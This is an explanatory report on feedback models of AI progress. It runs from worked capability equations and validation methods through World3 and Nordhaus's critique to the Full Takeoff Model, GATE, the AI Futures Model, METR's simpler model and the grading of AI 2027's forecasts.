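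| 0 | 2.10 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 7.8 | never |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 24 | after 18.5 years |
| 0.3 | 2.34 | 5.5 | 15 | 83 | after 14.4 years |

After three years the highest value is only 11 per cent above the lowest, a difference that could easily go undetected with present measurements of AI. After twelve years the highest value is more than ten times the lowest. The three versions start with the same capability and growth rate, so all of the difference comes from how strongly AI feeds back into research in each version.

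A tangent becomes infinite when its angle reaches π/2, or about 1.571. For a = 0.2, that happens when 0.464 + 0.06t = 1.571, which gives t = 18.5. Once AI does nearly all the research, each doubling of capability takes about 30 per cent less time than the one before, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into a limited time. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time, so this never happens. Nothing real can become infinite, so the result means the model lacks a balancing loop, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take. With a = 0.3 the infinity falls in 2040, but 2040 should not be read as a forecast date for anything, because the equation must fail before then. Calculating in yearly steps can hide the problem. With a = 0.2, this method gives a capability of about 198 in year 19, when the equation no longer has a solution.

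Suppose the available electricity can support a capability of at most 100. Multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/100) adds the missing loop. With a = 0.3, capability now reaches 38 in year 12 and levels off just below 100 by about year 18. The limit lowers the values for year 3 by only about 1 per cent, so it would not show up in early data.

The form of the equation matters as much as the numbers in it. If existing knowledge does not make research more productive, √A drops out of the equation. With a = 0.2 and no electricity limit, capability is then 2.0 in year 3 and only 6.3 in year 12, and it never becomes infinite. Uncertainty about the form of the equation is called structural uncertainty, and trying other values of a would not reveal it.

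### Calibration and sensitivity tests

Calibrating a model, unlike calibrating a forecaster, means choosing parameter values that make its output match past data. Suppose a team measures a capability of 2.25 in year 3. The original model with a = 0.2 matches that figure, but so does a model with no feedback from AI if its growth constant is 0.334 instead of 0.3. The two curves stay within about 2 per cent of each other over the first three years, but by year 12 the model with feedback has reached 24 and the other 9. Three years of capability data cannot distinguish the two models, but a different kind of data might, such as an experiment that measures how much slower researchers work without AI.

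In a sensitivity test, the modeller changes one assumption at a time and records how far the result moves. Raising the growth constant by a tenth, from 0.3 to 0.33, increases the year-12 capability from 24 to about 38. Raising the parameter *a* from 0.2 to 0.3 instead increases it to 83. A team that can fund one more study could use these results, along with how uncertain each parameter is, to decide what to measure.

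### How practitioners validate a model

In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas describes the essence of validity as "right behavior for the right reasons". The reasons are the model's structure, which a modeller tests by comparing each equation with what people know about the process it describes. In the worked model, the modeller would have to show that quadrupling capability doubles research productivity. Checking the equations one by one is not enough, because a model can seem plausible at every level and still produce results very different from reality when it is run, as the National Academies warn.

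An extreme-conditions test sets an input to a value so extreme that the right answer is obvious. If every AI chip failed, for example, AI could no longer contribute to research. The worked model doesn't include chips, so the AI capability it predicts would keep rising as before. It fails the test for every value of *a* above zero, including the one that fits the data best.

Modellers also compare simulated behaviour with the past. All three versions of the worked model would pass that test in year 3, which illustrates why Barlas considers such comparisons generally weak. In another paper, Barlas sets out a sequence of tests that starts with structure and ends with comparing behaviour patterns. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, wrote that historical fit contributes "little if anything" to confidence in a model.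 Yet a textbook section, *Summary of Confidence Building Tests*, calls a good visual fit an effective way to build confidence, because non-modellers easily understand it. Both may be right, since the textbook is about winning a client's confidence and Sterman is about whether the model deserves it. A close fit may therefore persuade a hospital board even though it is one of the weakest tests of a model.

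Pessoa and colleagues simulated how oil and gas research projects advance through the technology readiness levels. They take the model's agreement with expert understanding as confirmation that it is valid, but this check would not reveal an error that the experts share.

*Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* traces how the standard list of tests has changed. Forrester and his colleague Peter Senge proposed 17 tests in 1980. In 2000, John Sterman, who directed the system dynamics group at MIT, reduced the list to 12. He left out the tests of whether a model predicts behaviour correctly and added one for integration error, which the yearly steps produced above.

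Leaving out prediction makes sense if the purpose of a model is to compare policies, because a modeller can run the same model with and without a policy, and any error common to both runs may partly cancel out. Sterman's *All Models Are Wrong* (2002) describes the aim of system dynamics as finding policies that bring lasting improvement and avoiding those that provoke a reaction that defeats them.

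The worked model only partly supports that argument. The electricity limit lowers capability in year 12 by 5 per cent if a is 0, by 22 per cent if it is 0.2 and by 54 per cent if it is 0.3. The direction of the effect is the same in all three cases, but a government could have guessed that. To decide whether the limit is worthwhile, the government needs to know the size of the effect, which varies widely with a. A comparison of policies is more useful when the same policy does better under every plausible value of a.

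### World3 and The Limits to Growth

System dynamics models of AI are too recent for anyone to have checked their forecasts decades later. The longest test of system dynamics comes from a model of the world economy. Hayes recounts that Forrester sketched it in 1970 on the flight home from a meeting of the Club of Rome, a loose group looking for new approaches to social and environmental problems. A team at MIT that included Donella and Dennis Meadows expanded it into World3 and published the results in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*.

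World3 simulates population, industrial capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) identifies two main reinforcing loops in the model. A larger population has more births, after a delay of 15 to 30 years, and more industrial capital allows more investment. Limits on farmland and resources counteract both loops. In the standard run, which assumes no major change in policy, extracting scarce resources takes a growing share of industrial capital. That leaves less for food, services and new factories, and output and population then fall steeply.

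The team said that the book's twelve scenarios were not predictions, but also wrote that without major change, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". That is a conditional prediction, and it is too loose to check before the 2070s. The 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, was easier to check. Nordhaus (1992) reports in *Lethal Model 2* that food production per person in the sequel's baseline scenario peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40 per cent over three decades; in reality, no such fall happened.

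### Nordhaus's objections

The economist William Nordhaus's best-known criticism, made in 1973, was that in World2, Forrester's original model, "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data". His main example, given in an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), was population. Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people become richer, while almost every study had found the opposite. When Nordhaus changed this assumption in a simplified version of the model, it produced greater affluence than the world had ever seen.

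Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), by Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the modellers, describes Forrester's reply. Nordhaus had taken one equation, held the other influences on population constant, and compared the result with historical data in which all of them had changed. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates changed with income roughly as they did in the data. Bardi adds that the teams behind both models had calibrated them to historical data, at least loosely. By 1992 Nordhaus accepted that the World3 team had apparently fitted some equations, including the one for population, to data. He still objected that nobody had statistically estimated the equations for people's behaviour.

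His 1992 paper also contains a stronger argument, about structure. Nordhaus built a small growth model in which labour accounts for 60 per cent of output, capital for 20, and land and natural resources for 10 each. The population grows by 1 per cent a year, and the use of resources shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. Without technological progress, income per person falls indefinitely. To prevent the fall, yearly progress has to exceed

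0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25%.

The 0.2 is the combined share of land and resources, because neither grows with the population. Historical progress in developed countries has been 1 to 2 per cent a year, well above the threshold, so adding it turns decline into growth. The result also depends on Nordhaus's assumption that capital and labour can replace land and resources fairly easily.

Nordhaus was therefore unimpressed by the World3 team's sensitivity tests, which included doubling the stock of resources. Doubling a fixed stock delays its exhaustion but does not change the assumptions that make exhaustion fatal. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, replies that critics overlooked the scenarios with very optimistic assumptions about technology. In one of these, from the 2004 version of World3, technology improves by 4 per cent a year, but welfare still declines eventually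 because the technology becomes too expensive. A critic could accept that result and still ask what evidence supports the equation for the cost of technology.

Nordhaus wrote that critics would go too far if they called the pessimistic scenario impossible, and that only evidence about substitution and technological change could settle whether growth would continue. He did not claim to have shown that it would. The forecast from the worked model of AI likewise depends on the value of a, which somebody has to measure.

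Critics have also questioned World3 as a guide to policy. In the RAND paper *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated their model's suitability for guiding policy. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the scenario design contains a value judgement, since every path that assumes continued growth leads to collapse. When modellers compare policies, they can recommend only those they chose to include.

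### World3 against the data

Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version with observed data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. She counted how often each scenario was the closest match, allowing ties:

| Scenario | Assumptions | What happens | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
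| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and very fast technological progress | Moderate decline as technology costs rise | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same, plus changed social priorities | Population and welfare stabilise | 3 |

In earlier comparisons using the 1972 version, the researcher Graham Turner had found that business as usual matched the data most closely. Herrington calls the generally close fit a testament to the original team's work. The fit is some evidence for the model, because data that differed widely from all four scenarios would have discredited it. But the scenarios hardly diverge before 2020, so we cannot tell from data up to then whether the world is heading for collapse or stability. Data up to year 3 of the worked model have the same limitation.

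The comparison was also a weaker test than its fifty-year span suggests. The World3 team had recalibrated the model for the 1992 book, and Herrington rescaled several data series to agree with the scenarios in 1990 or later. For those series, the comparison tests only about three decades of change. She did not compare World3 with a simple extrapolation of each trend, which might have done as well. The model also clearly failed on food per person, which in all four scenarios moved in the opposite direction to the observed figures over the latest five years of data.

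Nebel and colleagues refitted the model. They varied 35 of its parameters one at a time, initially between 50 and 150 per cent of the starting value, and kept the value of each that best matched eight data series, mostly covering the last fifty years. They repeated this until the improvement levelled off. The overall error was 18 per cent lower than in the business-as-usual scenario. In the refitted model, growth still ended in collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion.

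Some of the improvement came from implausible parameter values. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. A structure test would reject that value, even though it helped the model match the data. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110. The fit to human welfare got worse, with about twice the error of the original scenario.

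Resource depletion and pollution, which cause collapse in World3, are also the hardest quantities in the model to compare with data. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) made this point when they recalibrated the model, and Nebel's team agrees. Nebel's team had to use fossil fuel consumption to represent all non-renewable resources and carbon dioxide to represent all pollution. Decades of growth data can therefore support the model's reinforcing loops while providing little evidence about the balancing loops that are supposed to end the growth. For this reason, Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the date of the peak. They add that the model's equations may no longer apply once a collapse begins, because societies would reorganise.

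Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, ran the refitted model and found that it predicted a slump in industrial output by 2025 at the latest, but the slump had not happened. Warm blames data distorted by the Covid-19 pandemic. He raised the initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, the value that best matched world production of motor vehicles, and the model then put the peak of industrial output at about the present. His explanation may be right, but a modeller who can increase the resources after each missed date can postpone the predicted collapse indefinitely. Warm compared three values for the stock with vehicle production and could not tell which was correct. He expects production between 2026 and 2028 to help decide.

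## Which feedback models of AI development exist, and what do they assume?

Most models of AI progress come from growth economics, which studies how investment and research raise output over decades. Few come from the system dynamics tradition that Forrester founded. Both fields use the same mathematics of accumulation and feedback, though growth economists write about production functions and system dynamics researchers write about stocks and flows.

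### The law the models share

Most of these models use some form of a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI software, it is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R.

S is software efficiency, or how much developers get from each unit of computation relative to a starting year. R is research effort, and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, R / S^β. If β is 0.5 and software is four times as efficient as in the starting year, researchers need twice the original effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. The worked model of AI capability, with its √A term, follows this law with β = 0.5 and R = 0.3 × (1 − a + a × A).

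If research effort stays constant, growth slows down. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research effort. Suppose each doubling of S multiplies R by 2^m. The growth rate then changes in proportion to S^(m−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5:

- if m is 0.3, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last
- if m is 0.5, every doubling takes the same time
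- if m is 0.7, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last.

Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if m is greater than β, and some limit must eventually stop that acceleration, as in the worked model. The models differ mainly in what they count as research effort and how much of it they assume AI can supply.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023) asked in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The resulting Full Takeoff Model extends Cotra's biological anchors by letting AI speed up the research and spending that Cotra had projected separately.

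At each time step, the model in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run. That figure determines which tasks AI can do. Three production functions, for goods and services, chip research and software research, combine human labour, machines and AI. Their outputs determine software efficiency, chip efficiency and spending at the next step.

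If AI automates a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but each increase adds less to output because output still depends on the remaining human tasks. Davidson puts the upper limit on the overall multiplier at 1/(1 − x)³, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by between two and eight.

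Spending depends on "wake-up", when investors notice what AI could earn. Davidson assumes this happens once AI can readily automate 6 per cent of tasks. From then on, the labour and capital devoted to chip research grow by 17 per cent a year instead of 4, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

Under Davidson's best-guess values, going from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks takes about 12 years with human investment alone, and about five years when AI also contributes. When Davidson sampled the parameters from ranges of plausible values, the median fell to about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than 0.8 years and a one-in-ten chance of more than 12.5.

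In a run with Davidson's preferred values, full automation occurs in about 2040. The median date across many sampled runs was 2043 in the report and 2045 in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. For a satellite due to retire in 2040, these dates range from its last year of service to five years later.

The result depends heavily on the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, but anything from ten to 100 million seemed plausible. One piece of evidence is that GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and that two more jumps of that size might be enough. Another extends the relation between brain size and IQ to a brain ten times larger than a human one. Neither measures the automation of work. The model also leaves out training data and most of the delay between building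 an AI and putting it to use.

### GATE

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending after wake-up grows at rates that Davidson chose. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead makes spending depend on what AI is worth. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on chips and software so as to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and research, which allow further automation.

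The share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀).

Here C is effective compute, C₀ is the level above which automation rises from its initial 10 per cent, and T is the level at which AI can do every task. By default, T is 10^36.5 operations and C₀ is about 10^31. Halfway between C₀ and T on a logarithmic scale, AI can do 55 per cent of tasks. Developers can also let a model compute for longer on a hard task. By default, this can extend its abilities as far as about 300 times more training would.

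The stock of computing hardware grows with purchases and loses 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI took that rate from failures among the 18,688 graphics processors of the Titan supercomputer. Buying chips faster makes each one more expensive, because chip factories take about two years to build. Better software raises the output of every chip in use, whereas better chip designs improve only the chips bought afterwards.

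With median parameters, GATE puts AGI in 2034. Some of those parameters rest on good data, but T does not. Epoch AI took it from Cotra's biological anchors, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41, and Davidson used the same kind of estimate. The forecasts from GATE, Cotra and Davidson are therefore not independent, and an error in the estimate would shift all three in the same direction.

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model also treat software research differently. Data from several areas of software suggest that each doubling of research effort yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which is enough for acceleration if AI labour grows in step with software. Epoch AI used this figure in GATE but assumed that research effort rises much less than proportionally with spending. In the notation above, m is 0.14 and β is 0.32, so software research would slow down even if spending on it kept pace with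 software efficiency. Growth in GATE therefore has to come from software, better chips and more chips combined.

GATE assumes a single far-sighted planner, which is a poor description of competing companies. The planner takes into account the full social benefit of research, which companies cannot fully capture, so GATE probably overstates investment by default, though an optional setting corrects for this. The model also leaves out training data and technological progress outside AI. A user can cap the size of training runs or tax chips, but electricity supply is not a separate variable. To test a limit on electricity from 2030, an analyst would first have to work out how large a training run the limit would allow.

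### The AI Futures Model

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues started from benchmarks instead of the brain. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, focuses on what happens inside one leading AI company.

1. **Effective compute.** The company divides its chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Only the training share counts towards effective compute.
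2. **Coding.** The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. The METR time horizon links effective compute to coding ability. Coders get in each other's way, so four times as many achieve only about twice as much.
3. **Experiment throughput.** Coding labour and chips together determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the people it surpasses.
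5. **Software progress.** Taste multiplied by experiment throughput gives research effort R. The law dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R then gives the new software efficiency, and the cycle starts again.

The formula for experiment throughput is

X = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where C is experiment compute, L coding labour and α the weight on compute, with both inputs adjusted for diminishing returns. The median estimate of ρ is about −0.15. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as coding labour grows, and X approaches a ceiling set by the number of chips. The modellers' 90 per cent range for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

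They divide progress into stages. An Automated Coder could replace the company's whole coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's research taste, so it can take over all the research. Superintelligence is much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. After the first stage, coding matters less because the company already has more code than its chips can test, and further acceleration depends mostly on research taste.

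If taste improves fast enough, it can by itself make each doubling quicker than the last, which the modellers call a taste-only singularity. This requires m to exceed β, where m is now the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute. With Lifland's parameters, this happens in 38 per cent of simulations. In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. In the team's previous model, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the one before.

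Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes three months. Ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times faster, would then take about ten months if each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and six and a half years if each takes 1.2 times as long. More chips would shorten the slower case.

With Lifland's parameters, the median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland's personal forecast was mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's parameters gave 2029, which Kokotajlo adjusted to 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that both forecasts had moved roughly a year and a half earlier within about three months.

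Changes to the model's structure moved the dates more than new evidence did. With median parameters, the *AI 2027* model put a coding milestone in January 2027, and the new model put a slightly different one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller AI speed-up before the milestone, partly because the team had mistakenly left out diminishing returns in the earlier model. Another year came from including experiment compute.

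The modellers must also choose the METR time horizon at which an AI counts as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years at 80 per cent success, which he later cut to one year. Nobody has measured tasks of that length. The modellers must also decide whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kokotajlo expects so, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Assuming steady exponential growth instead moved his date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

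### A version with eight parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight and drops both research taste and the time horizon. Its main equation is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

where L is human labour, f the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C computing power. When AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, people have ten times as much time for each remaining task. If α is 0.2, research effort rises by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The share f approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it.

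In the median simulation, AI can do 99 per cent of AI research tasks in 2032 without any self-sustaining acceleration in software. As f approaches 100 per cent, the labour term grows as software efficiency to the power m. For the parameter values METR allows, m is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, m > β, never holds. Automation advances because developers keep adding chips and staff and because software keeps improving, initially at fivefold a year.

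A planner can therefore expect near-complete automation of AI research in the 2030s without believing in an intelligence explosion. METR even suggests that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But the simpler model's central law and many of its assumptions come from the AI Futures Model, so its similar date only weakly confirms that model's forecast. METR calls the simpler model's parameter values "basically educated guesses" and doubts that the model can be tested on earlier years, because AI automated hardly any AI research before 2025.

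### Software, chip technology and chip production

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought studied the software loop in isolation by asking what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number and quality of chips stayed the same. The outcome then depends on whether AI finds improvements faster than the remaining ones get harder to find.

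Forethought compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Estimates for language models suggest that training efficiency doubles about every eight months and the cost of running a model halves about every 3.6 months. The first figure omits improvements made after the main training, and the second partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought uses a doubling time of about six months for both kinds of efficiency. If research effort had doubled once a year over the same period, software efficiency would have doubled twice for each doubling of effort.

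Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls this ratio r and simulates the loop. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, which is equivalent to m > β. The results also depend on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. As software approaches those limits, r falls and progress slows.

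Two further loops involve hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI helps to design better chips, which can run more AI. In the chip-production loop, AI raises output and speeds up construction, so the world can build more chip factories and data centres. Both are slower than the software loop, since a developer can install new software on existing chips within days but may wait years for a factory. The AI Futures Model includes neither loop. Lifland thinks they might matter even within a year, and so expects a somewhat faster transition to superintelligence than the model predicts.

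The loops can also accelerate together when none of them would alone. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, and AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip efficiency. If AI labour grows by 10 per cent a year, it can sustain software growth of 7 per cent and chip growth of 5 per cent. Together these raise AI labour by about 12 per cent a year, which supports still faster growth. The condition for acceleration is that the two values of r add up to more than 1. A forecaster who tested each loop separately would wrongly conclude that progress must slow down.

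### Would a shortage of chips stop the software loop?

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, their ideas would have to wait for time on the same chips. Growth in computing power may also explain much of past software progress, in which case Forethought's comparison overstates the researchers' contribution.

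METR's figures for the next few years show how large this effect could be. Software efficiency rises fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, while the research staff doubles once. That suggests an r of 2.3. But computing power also grows 2.6-fold a year, or 1.4 doublings. If α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, which are within METR's ranges, steady growth requires

β × 2.3 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.4,

so β is about 0.5. With the number of chips fixed, r is only 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the software loop fizzles out. The same growth rates support either conclusion, depending on how much of the progress came from chips.

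Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the number of experiments as fixed, but it does not keep the loop going in the calculation above, because past software improvements also reduced the compute per experiment and the estimate of β already includes that benefit. For the loop to continue, AI researchers would have to find such savings more easily than people have. If the largest models keep growing, experiments at their scale may not need any less compute.

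Another answer is that AI could choose better experiments, a skill called research taste. The AI Futures Model gives this effect a large role, since better taste raises research effort without using more chips. The model's formula implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher in taste would have about 50 times that researcher's taste. No human researcher is close to that level, and the evidence on how taste varies among people includes a survey with only 12 responses. Lifland adds that a company with abundant AI labour could move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

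Training time is a separate obstacle. If each new model takes three months to train, the company cannot produce a new generation every week, however good its ideas are. Forethought expects developers to shorten training runs as algorithms improve. This would gradually remove the delay, but each generation would improve less on the last.

An AI company could test part of the dispute by giving some of its research teams a tenth of their usual computing power and measuring how much they slow down. For a design that must last until 2038, the answer matters more for how suddenly AI might improve than for whether it improves. The number of chips will almost certainly grow by then, and in METR's version that growth is enough to automate nearly all AI research without an explosion.

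### Public harm and regulation

None of these models includes the public's reaction to AI. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, built one that does, using the system dynamics software Insight Maker. In its main reinforcing loop, better AI provides better tools and attracts investment, which lead to still better AI. In the balancing loop, AI causes harm and raises fears of losing control over it, and public anger then leads to regulation that limits further advances. Lobbying by AI companies weakens the balancing loop, and activism strengthens it.

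The team also built a small model of a self-reinforcing process and a limit that tries to catch up with it. If A is AI capability and L the strength of the limits on it, one pair of equations that behaves in the same way is

dA/dt = a × (A − L) and dL/dt = b × (A − L).

Capability (A) and limits (L) both grow in proportion to the gap between them, at rates a and b respectively. If b is smaller than a, the gap widens and capability grows exponentially. If they are equal, capability grows in a straight line, and if b is larger, it levels off. Starting from A = 1 and L = 0 with a at 0.5, capability levels off at 2 if b is 1, and at 6 if b is 0.6. A government that reacts only slightly faster than AI improves therefore stops capability growth much later, and at a much higher level, than one that reacts much faster.

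The full model does not produce a forecast date. Its variables run from 0 to 1, where 1 represents AGI. The team adjusted the model's structure when a result seemed implausible, so plausible output is not evidence that the model is right. The team has not yet run a systematic sensitivity analysis, and sees the model as mainly useful for exposing people's unnoticed assumptions. The model treats harm as a steady rate of incidents, although a single disaster might change the law within weeks.

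### Loops and evidence compared

The table lists the feedback loops in each model. It includes a loop only if the model calculates the effect, so it excludes growth paths that the modeller enters by hand.

| Model | Software | Hardware | Investment | Data | Regulation | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GATE | Yes, through spending | Yes, through spending | Yes | No | No, but users can add limits | No |
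| AI Futures Model | Yes | No | No | No, assumed to keep pace with algorithms | No | No |
| METR's simpler model | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Forethought's software model | Yes | No, held constant | No | Counted as software | No | No |
| AI Safety Camp model | Within general capability | Not separate | Yes | Not separate | Yes | Yes |

The hospital's network product needs both a capable AI and a regulator's approval. The models give dates only for the AI, because the one that covers regulation doesn't include any dates.

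The quantities that matter most to the forecasts are mostly the least well measured:

| Quantity | Used in | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip failures and factory construction times | GATE | Measured |
| Recent growth of the METR time horizon | AI Futures Model | Measured on benchmark tasks |
| Growth of software efficiency | All except the AI Safety Camp model | Estimated, with wide disagreement |
| Returns to software research | Full Takeoff Model, GATE, Forethought | Estimated from a few fields; GATE relies partly on a chess program |
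| Computation needed to train AGI | Full Takeoff Model, GATE | Guessed, mainly from brains and evolution |
| METR time horizon of an Automated Coder | AI Futures Model | Guessed |
| Growth of AI's research taste | AI Futures Model | Inferred from AI's progress at other skills |
| Speed at which harm leads to regulation | AI Safety Camp model | Guessed |

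## How have the feedback models of AI held up against events?

The feedback models with the fullest public record come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group has since graded the scenario, rebuilt the model behind it, and moved its dates later once and earlier three times.

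### Grading AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) measures the pace of events as a fraction of the pace in the scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion in the scenario in June 2025, about two months after publication. It actually reached that figure in October, about six months after publication, which is a third of the predicted pace. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion against $18 billion in the scenario.

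Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, so the estimate depends partly on how they group the predictions. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75 per cent, and in August the team put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

AI 2027 places the period from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, the period would fall between 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for this moved their 65 per cent dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

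The scenario was faster than most of the team expected, so a pace below 1 does not mean that their forecasts were wrong. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one member wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that others had later dates, and suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one. Reality should be slower than such a scenario about four times in five.

The grade is also weak evidence about the feedback loop, because revenue and benchmark scores could have grown as they did without AI speeding up research at all. The relevant measure is how much AI speeds up software research, which Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in February to be behind the scenario.

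Older models have likewise done better on investment than on research. According to a review of Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's work, quoted in the LessWrong comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both forecasters came close on spending and on computation per dollar. But they had algorithms improving by 30 per cent a year, when the actual rate was 200 per cent. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the forecast rate and 243-fold at the actual one. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper, which measured progress on a single image-recognition task.

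### Criticism of the time horizon curve

The best-known criticism of the model behind *AI 2027* is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer titotal. It concerns a version of the model in which each doubling of the METR time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes five months, all future doublings together take

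5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months,

and the time horizon then becomes infinite. The 50 months are the same whether AI can now do tasks of an hour or of a second. titotal objected that the shape of the curve, for which there was little evidence, largely determined the date. The critique also pointed out that a graph the team had circulated did not match the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge the error in the graph, which also affects the grade. METR's 80 per cent time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the graph's curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model.

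The team still used a curve of this kind in its December 2025 model, but has become more critical of it. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Both the shape of the curve and the time horizon an Automated Coder needs remain in dispute.

### Revised dates

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor, mainly because the team had changed the equations. In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The table gives each forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder:

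| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from faster growth in the METR time horizon. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies, who kept predicting early automation of their own work.

In August the team added two other ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20, so uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months at his estimated doubling time of five months,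 which gives a date of May 2028.

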